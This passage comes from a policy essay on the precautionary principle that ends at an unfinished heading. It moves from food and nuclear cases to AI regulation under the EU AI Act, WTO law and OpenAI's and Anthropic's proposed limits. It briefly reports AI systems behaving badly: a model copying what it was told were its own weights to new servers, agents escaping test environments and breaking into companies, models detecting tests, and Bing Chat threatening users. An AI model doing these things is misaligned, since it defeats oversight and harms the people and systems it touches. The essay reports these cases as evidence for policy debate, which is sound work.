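But 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because the 88 cases are not a random sample of precautionary measures. A needless restriction on an obscure chemical, for example, might never appear in a book. Some of the 32 unsettled cases may also be false alarms, since it is hard to show with high confidence that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. For instance, they count the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, which many food scientists would dispute.

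More importantly, their definition excludes much of what critics complain about, namely regulators who are right about a risk but respond to it badly. They count aflatoxins as a real risk, but Majone never denied the danger. He objected that the stricter limit did too little good. They also count the insecticide DDT as a real risk, but critics complain that restrictions on it let malaria kill people.

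### Is Europe more cautious than the United States?

Wiener and Rogers showed in 2002 that Europe is more cautious than the United States about some risks and less cautious about others. Europe was stricter about hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about BSE, both in beef and in blood donations. Taken alone, the trade disputes over hormones and modified crops suggest that Europe is more cautious overall.

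*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2005) compared how strictly the two sides regulated 100 risks in each year from 1970 to 2004. The risks were not hand-picked but drawn at random from a list of almost 3,000 compiled from the literature. The study found no significant difference in strictness when averaged over all the risks. It found some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European strictness from about 1990, but relative strictness had not changed for most of the risks that showed a common pattern.

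Because the study used random selection, it is much better evidence about general strictness than a few famous disputes. It suggests that writing the precautionary principle into a treaty does not make a government cautious about everything, as one would expect from Sunstein's argument. But the study only compared the two sides' strictness, so it cannot show whether both were too strict or too lax. It also did not measure how many people the rules protected, and it ended before the EU's more recent restrictions on pesticides.

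### What closing Japan's reactors cost

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down its nuclear reactors. Utilities burned more imported fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose. The increases varied by region because some regions had depended more on nuclear power than others. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) uses these differences to estimate how higher prices affected electricity consumption, and how many more people died in cold weather as a result.

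"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle", a study of Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident, estimates that the resulting rise in electricity prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the country's 21 largest cities, which contain about 28 per cent of the population. For comparison, it cites an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. The evacuation was also a precaution, and many of those who died as a result were old or ill.

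The study gives unusually direct evidence that a precautionary measure can kill people who never appear in the debate about it. An elderly person who turns down the heating in Sapporo is much less visible than a damaged reactor. The estimate leaves out deaths from any extra air pollution from burning fossil fuels.

Whether Japan was right to close the reactors, though, depends on how the deaths from higher prices compare with the deaths the closures might have prevented in later accidents. The closures could not save anyone from the accident that had already happened. On the study's figures, they would have prevented as many deaths as they caused only if they had averted almost one more accident on the same scale within four years. That seems very unlikely, although a worse accident near a large city could have killed many more people, and in 2011 nobody knew how well the other reactors would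 withstand an earthquake.

The estimate also depends on how the government handled the closures. It could have helped poorer households pay their winter bills while the reactors were shut for inspection, which would probably have prevented some of the deaths. It could also have tried to finish the safety reviews sooner. Japan introduced new nuclear safety standards in July 2013, but no reactor restarted under them until August 2015.

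## The argument for acting early on advanced AI

Precaution is easiest to defend when a harm could be severe and permanent, further research could reveal how likely it is, and caution costs little in the meantime. Some researchers and lawyers think advanced AI is such a case. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI might cause severe or irreversible harm.
2. Decisive evidence of the danger may come too late to prevent the harm.
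3. Governments can take measures now at a tolerable cost.
4. Governments are therefore justified in restricting advanced AI before the science is settled.

The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone, because a cheap measure can be useless or can add to the danger by giving less careful developers a lead. The argument also requires a fourth premise, that the measures would reduce the danger overall, and much of the dispute is about that premise.

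### How strong is the evidence of danger?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the main international review of the evidence on the dangers of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report draws on research published before December 2025. The evidence varies greatly from one danger to another.

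| Danger | Evidence by late 2025 | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI; in one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software | Will attackers or defenders gain more? |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make weapons | How far would the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still stop them? |
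| Loss of control | Models showed some of the relevant abilities in laboratories, but usually failed in basic ways or were easy to detect | Will these abilities grow into a real danger? |

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time could not do this. But in one experiment, a model given the opportunity copied files to new servers after researchers had told it the files were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Like the 2017 rat study of E171, this result gives reason for concern but little evidence of how likely the harm is.

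The evidence has grown since then. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure test environments and broke into other companies' systems. These incidents were not a loss of control in the sense above, but they make it harder to dismiss the subject as fiction, as an American technology industry group did in 2024 when it said such scenarios had "no basis in reality".

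Experts disagree about how worrying this is. In 2025 Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts, 78 per cent of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The respondents fell into two broad camps, one regarding AI as a controllable tool and the other as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report published in March 2025. Seventy per cent opposed halting research on human-level AI until full safety and control mechanisms exist, although 77 per cent would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue human-level AI directly. Neither survey used a random sample of the field, and both came before the break-ins of 2026. They suggest that many experts accept that AI might do severe harm but reject the most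 drastic response.

The first premise is therefore fairly secure, because it requires only a possibility. AI-enabled cyberattacks are already much more than a possibility. Loss of control is a plausible hazard of AI, but nobody can yet estimate the risk.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful. If they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Their review recommends no policy, and the dilemma by itself favours neither early action nor delay.

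The dilemma justifies early action only if waiting for evidence is the greater danger. For some AI risks, there are three reasons to think it is. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so evidence that emerges after release may be of little use. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous ability. Finally, a loss of control might leave no opportunity to learn from the mistake. Vanuatu's ambassador made a similar point about climate change in 1991, saying "The proof, we fear, will kill us" (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

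Many other harms give more warning. Scams and cyberattacks leave victims who can report them, and the effects on jobs will probably emerge gradually. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species. If this view is right, people will usually be able to learn from smaller failures before larger ones occur, as they did with electrical fires. Lesser failures might precede even loss of control, and the 2026 break-ins could be such a warning. The premise that evidence will arrive late is therefore much stronger for some dangers than for others.

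Unreliable tests also create a problem for people who want early restrictions. A temporary restriction makes most sense if research during the delay can show whether the product is dangerous. If a model behaves well only because it detects that researchers are testing it, another six months of similar tests may not show whether it is dangerous. The government would then have to improve the tests or admit that the restriction has no foreseeable end.

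The previous edition of the review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes two approaches that might ease the dilemma. One is an early warning system, in which new evidence of risk triggers measures that the company or government chose in advance. The other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a new model. The second is more cautious because a model stays off the market until the developer provides that evidence, as a pesticide does in the EU until it is approved. An early warning system leaves the model on sale until someone detects a problem, so it depends on good monitoring.

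### Does asking for evidence cause delay?

Microsoft's AI assistant Bing Chat, launched in 2023, occasionally threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the episode to show that AI companies hold much of the evidence about their products and can choose what to disclose. Companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI. If governments act only on existing evidence, they will tend to neglect dangers that companies don't disclose or that are hard to measure.

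Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to put off regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a related danger, information capture, in which companies gain control over regulatory decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply.

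The tobacco comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but there was already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer by 1965, when the tobacco industry's allies were asking Congress to wait. Even many people who worry about losing control of AI agree that the evidence for that risk is thin, so someone who asks for more may simply be pointing that out.

More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, like a requirement to print nutritional information on food. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing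 evidence.

They propose 15 measures of this kind. Governments could require the developers of the most capable models to register them, commission independent risk assessments, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a model down. Laws could also protect employees who report violations. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one by setting up a government institute that studies AI risks.

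Registration is cheap, and its main drawback is unnecessary paperwork for some companies. Independent assessments cost more and may require access to trade secrets. Letting courts compare one developer's safety documents with another's could expose companies to expensive lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do many of these things voluntarily, but that is less reassuring for smaller developers.

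Process rules are therefore good support for the premise that governments can act now at a tolerable cost, but they prevent little harm by themselves. If a risk assessment shows that a model can help make a weapon, the government still has to restrict the model or persuade its developer to do so.

Some restrictions also impose a fairly small burden if they are short. In 2026, OpenAI at first gave its model GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. The company released it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). Such a limit is far less burdensome than an indefinite ban, but it helps only if the government can complete a meaningful assessment in the time available.

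### The evidence-based programme

The main target of the warning about delay was an article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that if governments want to adopt "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. They proposed four steps:

- classify the ways in which AI could cause harm
- study the marginal risk of each, meaning the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology
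- classify the policies that governments could adopt
- draw up a blueprint that recommends policies for different conditions in society

Measuring marginal risk is sensible. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only what a library already offers, restricting the chatbot will protect nobody. However, the comparison with existing technology is much harder to make for loss of control, because no earlier technology poses the same danger.

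Casper and colleagues find the steps easy to agree with but too vague, because nobody could tell when researchers had completed them. They note that a large database of AI risks existed before the article appeared, so the first step was arguably already done. They also criticise the article for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article's authors added a note in October 2024 saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming any.

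The two groups agree more than this exchange suggests. The 2024 article also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, though it did not specify what regulators should do about them. An expanded version in the journal *Science* in 2025 argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. Bommasani and Stephen Casper belonged to the same writing group for the 2026 international review. Both sides would let governments collect evidence early and see a case for demanding more evidence before costly restrictions.

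They disagree mainly about what should happen while the research continues. The blueprint could be the most valuable of the four steps if it specified which test results or incidents would lead to which measures. A government with such a plan would not have to start debating its response when the evidence arrived. Without specific triggers, a company could always say that the evidence was not yet good enough.

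### Does international law already require action?

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, make a bolder claim. They argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Their argument has four main steps, and each is open to challenge:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment.
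2. The alarm among AI experts is enough to show a threat of serious or irreversible damage.
3. The principle requires states to act, instead of merely permitting them to.
4. Human rights law gives effect to that duty through the right to life.

To support treating precaution as a general principle, the article cites the many treaties that include it and legal scholars who see it spreading into public health and other fields. But its footnotes also cite the *EC-Biotech* panel, which found no authoritative ruling that precaution was a principle of general international law, and a scholar who thinks that in general international law it applies only to the environment. International courts have since given precaution more weight, but mostly in environmental cases. It is reasonable to argue that the principle should cover AI, but the rulings do not establish that it already does.

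Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human existence at all. In the most important step of their argument, they reason that because many leading experts are worried, "the level of alarm" meets the threshold in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration.

But Principle 15 rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay only once there is a threat, so it does not help show that a threat exists. Someone has to give a reason to think the harm could happen. International judges looked for "plausible indications of potential risks" in the seabed mining opinion, EU judges reject purely hypothetical risks, and WTO judges in the hormones case gave little weight to an expert who had not studied the specific question.

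The number of worried experts shows that the concern is respectable, but it doesn't explain the reasons for it. The article's list of worried people also includes entrepreneurs and broadcasters who have done no research on the subject. Its main survey evidence is from 2022, when over a third of the researchers in one survey agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. The article says that these same people put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, but that figure comes from a separate survey, in which nearly half of the respondents gave an estimate that high.

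The article could make a better case by citing experiments and incidents in which models exploit loopholes in their tests, copy files to new servers or break out of a secure environment. Judges look for this kind of indication, and it might satisfy the seabed chamber's standard for some risks, such as autonomous cyberattacks. It is much less clear that this evidence indicates a threat of extinction, because that conclusion requires a long chain of further assumptions about what future systems will be able to do.

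Druzin and colleagues emphasise that the Rio Declaration uses mandatory wording, and cite a judge of the International Court of Justice who thought precaution could be an obligation to act. But that wording only forbids using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, so a government could still decline to restrict AI because it thought the measures would not work. The seabed opinion did describe a duty, but the mining rules at issue already included precaution.

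They also consider making developers prove that their systems are safe, which they find logical because developers know the systems best. They concede that a general reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support.

Human rights treaties protect the right to life by requiring states to protect people from foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. The UN Human Rights Committee says a threat need not be imminent. As an example, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which the committee considered dangers to Torres Strait Islanders from a rise in sea level expected over 10 to 15 years. The committee found that Australia had violated other rights, but it did not find a violation of the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islands.

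The European cases cited for acting early on AI concerned better-known dangers than those of advanced AI. In one, a methane explosion at a Turkish rubbish tip killed people living nearby, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. The cases show that a state must act on a known danger before anyone dies, but they give weaker support for a duty to act when scientists dispute whether the danger exists.

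Enforcement would be difficult too. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. The United States has not accepted the Human Rights Committee's power to hear individual complaints, and China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

If a court accepted every step, states would have to assess the risks and adopt a suitable framework of law and supervision, but they could choose the means. The article does not specify what AI rules should contain. Some of the process rules described above might be enough, so a legal duty to act early would not necessarily require states to stop anyone from building AI.

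### The benefits that restrictions would cost

Opponents of early regulation argue that society would lose some of AI's benefits. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of any consensus that it threatens human existence. He would postpone regulation aimed at that threat until regulators know more. They also quote a 2019 paper by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, which argued that applying the precautionary principle to AI will discourage people from adopting it and so harm economic growth, competitiveness and social progress. ITIF thought exaggerated fears were leading to barriers where existing or more carefully drawn rules would be enough.

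People already get some of these benefits from AI in medicine, education and research. But the benefits of future models, like their dangers, are forecasts. McGinnis, who advises waiting, also assumes that better knowledge will arrive before the harm, which supporters of early action deny. His argument is stronger against a broad restriction on ordinary uses of AI than against a short test of a new and unusually capable model.

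Another objection concerns the form of the rules. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024) argues that frameworks derived from the precautionary principle suit older AI systems built to analyse large data sets but fit generative models such as ChatGPT poorly. It argues instead for rules for specific applications, decided case by case.

The same model might draft a wedding speech and suggest a drug dose, but only the second use calls for medical regulation. Regulating AI by application lets a health regulator test the dosing tool on realistic cases and leave the speeches alone. But rules on applications cannot deal with every danger. They would not stop someone from stealing a model's weights, and they might not cover an agent that breaks into another company during the developer's own tests, before it has any application. Governments can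 regulate most uses case by case and also set a few rules for the most capable models.

### Preparing society instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take AI's power more seriously than many opponents of regulation do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast that transformation happens. In their view, both people who focus on slowing AI's progress and company leaders who promise instant abundance overlook this.

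They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models with human intentions and limiting their spread will be enough. They favour a broad set of defences and regard resilience as the most neglected. In AI policy, resilience means society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. For example, a hospital that has secure computers and can keep working on paper will survive a cyberattack whether a criminal or an AI agent launched it.

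Resilience has an advantage over restriction when the evidence is poor, because a government can strengthen a power grid without knowing which model is dangerous or whether extinction is likely. The work will be useful even if AI turns out to be harmless, and it also protects against models from countries that ignore the rules. Resilience works least well against harm that is impossible to recover from, which is the kind that most concerns Druzin and colleagues.

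Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as an aim in itself. As an example, they cite opposition to self-driving cars that they say are safer than human drivers. Their position is therefore compatible with a short restriction that gives hospitals or power companies time to prepare, but it counts against one that governments leave in place while nobody prepares.

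### When delay adds to the danger

Holding back AI could lead to deaths if it delays new treatments. The right to life is relevant here too, since UNESCO has urged states to use AI to improve health and protect life. The number of deaths would depend on what else slows medicine down. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the view that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years, and they want to find ways to make drug testing faster. While trials remain slow, holding back a new model for three months may delay few cures, but the same restriction will do more harm if testing becomes much faster.

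A delay could also let a less careful developer take the lead. Restrictions on food additives rarely have this problem, because Europeans are no worse off if a foreign company gets ahead in making a whitener they do not eat. A dangerous AI system, however, could harm people even in countries that had banned it.

Suppose two developers are racing to build a powerful system (the figures here are invented). The careful developer has a 90 per cent chance of finishing first, and its system would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The careless developer has a 10 per cent chance of finishing first, and its system would have a 5 per cent chance of causing one. The overall chance of catastrophe is 2.3 per cent. A government then makes the careful developer spend six more months on testing, which cuts the danger from its system to 1 per cent but gives its rival more time.

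| Policy | Chance that the careless developer finishes first | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10% | 2.3% |
| Delay for the careful developer only | 20% | 1.8% |
| Delay for the careful developer only | 40% | 2.6% |
| Delay for both | 10% | 1.4% or less |

The government's delay makes a catastrophe less likely if the careless developer's chance of finishing first stays below about 33 per cent, and more likely if it rises above that. The objection is therefore sound in principle, but whether it applies depends on how close the rival is and how much the testing achieves. A company that says it must hurry because its competitors are reckless should be able to give some evidence on both points.

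A delay that binds both developers avoids the problem, but it requires an agreement and a way to check that both sides comply. Druzin and colleagues think precaution already obliges states to cooperate. They rely partly on a 2001 order in a dispute over a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The judges held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks and devise ways to deal with them. A similar duty for AI would be much less than a joint limit on development, but governments that shared their test results would know more about how dangerous the systems were and how close the race was.

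## Testing AI restrictions against the conditions for provisional measures

The SPS Agreement does not cover AI, so a government cannot use Article 5.7 to defend a restriction on an AI model and need not meet its four conditions. The conditions are still a useful model for any restriction adopted before anyone can assess the risk. They require a real gap in the evidence, some information that supports the measure, research to fill the gap, and a review.

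### Which WTO rules apply to AI

Other WTO agreements do apply to AI, and which one applies depends on what a company sells across the border. A delivery robot is a product, so a mandatory rule on the AI inside it would probably fall under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT). A subscription to a chatbot that runs on foreign servers looks more like a service, which the General Agreement on Trade in Services covers. WTO members have not settled how to classify downloaded software, such as the weights of an open model.

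The TBT Agreement has no counterpart to Article 5.7, and has less need for one because it does not require "sufficient scientific evidence". Under its Article 2.2, a rule must pursue a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security, and restrict trade no more than necessary. Judges consider the available scientific and technical information, but a government does not need a risk assessment and has no duty to do research. The closest equivalent to a review requirement is Article 2.3, which forbids keeping a rule if the reasons for it no longer exist or if a less restrictive rule would now be enough.

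The two agreements on goods have a common origin. According to *A Map of the World Trade Organization Law of Domestic Regulation* (Marceau and Trachtman, 2014), negotiators at first meant only to strengthen the health provisions of an older code on product standards. By 1988 they had decided that health measures needed their own agreement. The danger from a pest depends on where the goods come from, so governments sometimes have to treat countries differently, which was hard to fit into a code against discrimination.

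The services agreement has no rule on provisional measures either. A government must open a service sector to foreign companies only as far as it has promised to, and it can justify breaking a promise if doing so is necessary to protect life, health or public order. WTO law also has national security exceptions, which a government restricting very capable AI would probably invoke.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

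The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the law).

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. (The bill on pesticide approvals is a separate omnibus.) European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives the dates that now apply:

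| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on AI practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
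| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules for practical reasons, not because the systems had turned out to be safer. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards and late preparations by national governments, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

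Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU mainly gave itself more time. The delay lets companies see the standards before they have to comply, but it produces no evidence on whether the demands are justified. A review of the kind Article 5.7 requires would have to examine whether they are.

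### A threshold measured in arithmetic

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those that are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.

Developers often estimate this total by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion weights it would need about 1.08 × 10²⁵, and the presumption would apply.

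The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties do not keep the model off the market, although the Commission can restrict or withdraw it.

**Missing evidence.** Legislators used the amount of computing as a proxy for danger because they had no reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is. Whether the evidence is insufficient in the WTO sense depends on which danger is being assessed. Assessors probably know enough about AI-enabled cyberattacks to describe that risk adequately in words. For loss of control, they cannot yet say whether the risk is negligible or serious. Article 5.7 would require a government to treat the two risks separately, but the computing threshold triggers the same duties for both.

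**Supporting information.** In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, showed that language models get predictably better at predicting text as developers use more computing power to train them. This is good evidence that computing power is linked to ability, though the link changes as methods improve. If the computing needed for the same result halved each year (an invented rate), a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 could be matched in 2026 by one that took only 5 × 10²⁴. The newer model would escape the presumption, although it could do just as much harm.

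The threshold would probably still pass the WTO test of a rational relationship between a measure and the information it is based on, because the Act provides for models that the threshold misclassifies. A developer can argue that its model is an exception even though it meets the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

**Research.** The developer has to test its own model, much as a pesticide company has to test its product. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but it does not have to. Leaving the testing to developers makes sense for questions about a particular model. But developers have little reason to study whether 10²⁵ is the right threshold, so a government bound by Article 5.7 would have to do that research.

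**Review.** The threshold meets this condition least well. The Commission must change it when necessary to keep up with the technology, but the Act gives no timetable. The threshold never lapses, so it stays where legislators set it in 2024 unless the Commission acts. Developers can ask the Commission to reassess a model's designation after six months if they have new reasons.

### Provisional bans and regular reviews

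Article 79 of the AI Act uses the word "provisional" in a different sense from Article 5.7. Suppose a company sells an app that turns photographs of people into realistic nude images without their consent, which the EU has banned since 2 December. A national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale, investigates and finds that the app breaks the law. It gives the company at most 15 working days to fix or withdraw the app. If the company does not comply, the authority must take "provisional measures", such as banning the app from the national market.

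The ban in this example is provisional because the other member states and the Commission have not yet had a chance to object, not because evidence is lacking. If none of them objects within 30 days, the law treats the ban as justified. If one does, the Commission decides within 60 days. These deadlines apply to prohibited practices like this one, and in other cases they are three months and six months.

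These deadlines are much firmer than the "reasonable period" in Article 5.7. But a government that neglects its review loses the protection of Article 5.7, whereas a ban under Article 79 becomes secure if no one objects. That is reasonable for an app that clearly breaks the law, but it would be a poor way to handle a suspected danger, because a lack of objections from other governments does not show that anyone has studied it.

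Article 82 is closer to precaution because it covers high-risk systems that meet every legal requirement but still present a risk. For example, hospital software might pass all its tests, but nurses might then notice that it underrates chest pain in women. The authority would have to make the supplier remove the risk. But the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the article does not require anyone to do research if the nurses' reports are unclear.

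National authorities also have little power over the most capable models, because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment makes its AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems built on such a model by the model's developer or another company in the same group. A national regulator worried about a leading developer's chatbot will therefore usually have to persuade the Commission to act, as Italy had to with genetically modified maize.

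Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The 2024 text also requires a report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The yearly duty has already had some effect, since the preamble to the Omnibus refers to it when explaining the two new bans. But these are reviews of legislation, so if the Commission concluded that a duty on developers was pointless, they would still have to obey it until the law changed.

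### OpenAI's moving limit

An OpenAI proposal resembles a provisional measure more closely than most of the AI Act does, although it has no legal force. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) summarises its two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

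OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, an idea its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. For each token, the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. The *loss* is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

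loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss would be (ln 2 + ln 8) / 2 = ln 4 and its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time. More capable models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

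Four days later, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that, as a limit, it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy for developers to game, and push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.

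One drawback of a limit on loss is that developers calculate loss before reinforcement learning begins. Two models could therefore have the same loss even if one company had gone on to train its model intensively to break into computers. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning without breaching it. It might also cheat, for example by training a model to do badly on the test text without making it worse at anything else.

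OpenAI's proposal does well on the first of the four conditions. It ties the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, so developers know which evidence they lack. Japan's testing rule for fruit failed partly because nobody was studying whether varieties differed. Measuring loss for years would be a similar mistake, since it would not show whether people can monitor the models. Pachocki's plan avoids this, at least on paper. As Kaplan describes it, a developer must stop at a point set by loss and other measurements, and when it may continue depends on progress in understanding and monitoring AI.

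The proposal also has some information behind it. In a post that Constantin describes, OpenAI said it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent had broken out of a secure test environment. This supports caution about monitoring, but it does not show which perplexity score would be dangerous.

The proposal is weaker on research and review. Developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards, but Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say who would check them, what would happen to a company that broke the rules, or where the first limit should be. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. As a criticism of movable limits, this is too harsh, because provisional measures are also supposed to change with the evidence. But a limit without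 a number cannot restrict anyone, and if each developer judges its own safeguards, commercial pressure may determine when the limit moves.

Anthropic announced more definite restrictions on itself the same day. Landymore (*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment.

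The 14-day wait has a clear end, but it ends whether or not Anthropic has learnt anything. The six-week delay is closer to Article 5.7 because the company said what it wanted to achieve during it. To match Article 5.7 fully, Anthropic would have to let someone outside the company judge whether it had succeeded, and extend the delay if it had not.

### Nobody agrees how to assess the risk

Article 5.7 assumes that scientists know how to assess a risk but lack the information to do so. For AI, scientists also have not agreed on how to assess the risks.

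Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where governments commonly set an acceptable level of risk and companies must show they stay within it. American nuclear operators, for example, must show that the chance of serious damage to a reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the chance of people losing control of an AI model.

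However, a risk assessment does not have to include a figure, and WTO law accepts assessments in words. The British nuclear regulator, which relies less on numbers, asks operators to list the hazards and show that the cost of reducing the risks further would be disproportionate to the benefit. AI developers could write a similar document.

The greater difficulty is that experts disagree about which tests to trust, partly because models can detect some of them. If no result would count as an adequate assessment, a provisional restriction could become permanent. Austria's claim that some risks of modified maize were incalculable had the same problem. A government restricting AI should therefore say in advance which results would lead it to relax the restriction, even if it has to revise these criteria as tests improve.

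AI also has no equivalent of Codex, whose food standards give governments a legal safe harbour and exporters a benchmark. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is similarly presumed to have complied with the law. But as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission points developers to a code of practice, which does not carry the presumption. Any standards it did request would be European, so a developer in California or Beijing might not accept them as a neutral measure of whether the EU was being unusually strict.

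A government could still apply the four conditions without such a body. Codex had no standard for the hormone MGA, and the WTO Appellate Body refused to treat international assessments of the other hormones as conclusive. The lack of a shared standard matters more for small countries, which often adopt Codex limits because they cannot assess every residue themselves.

### A product that changes while regulators study it

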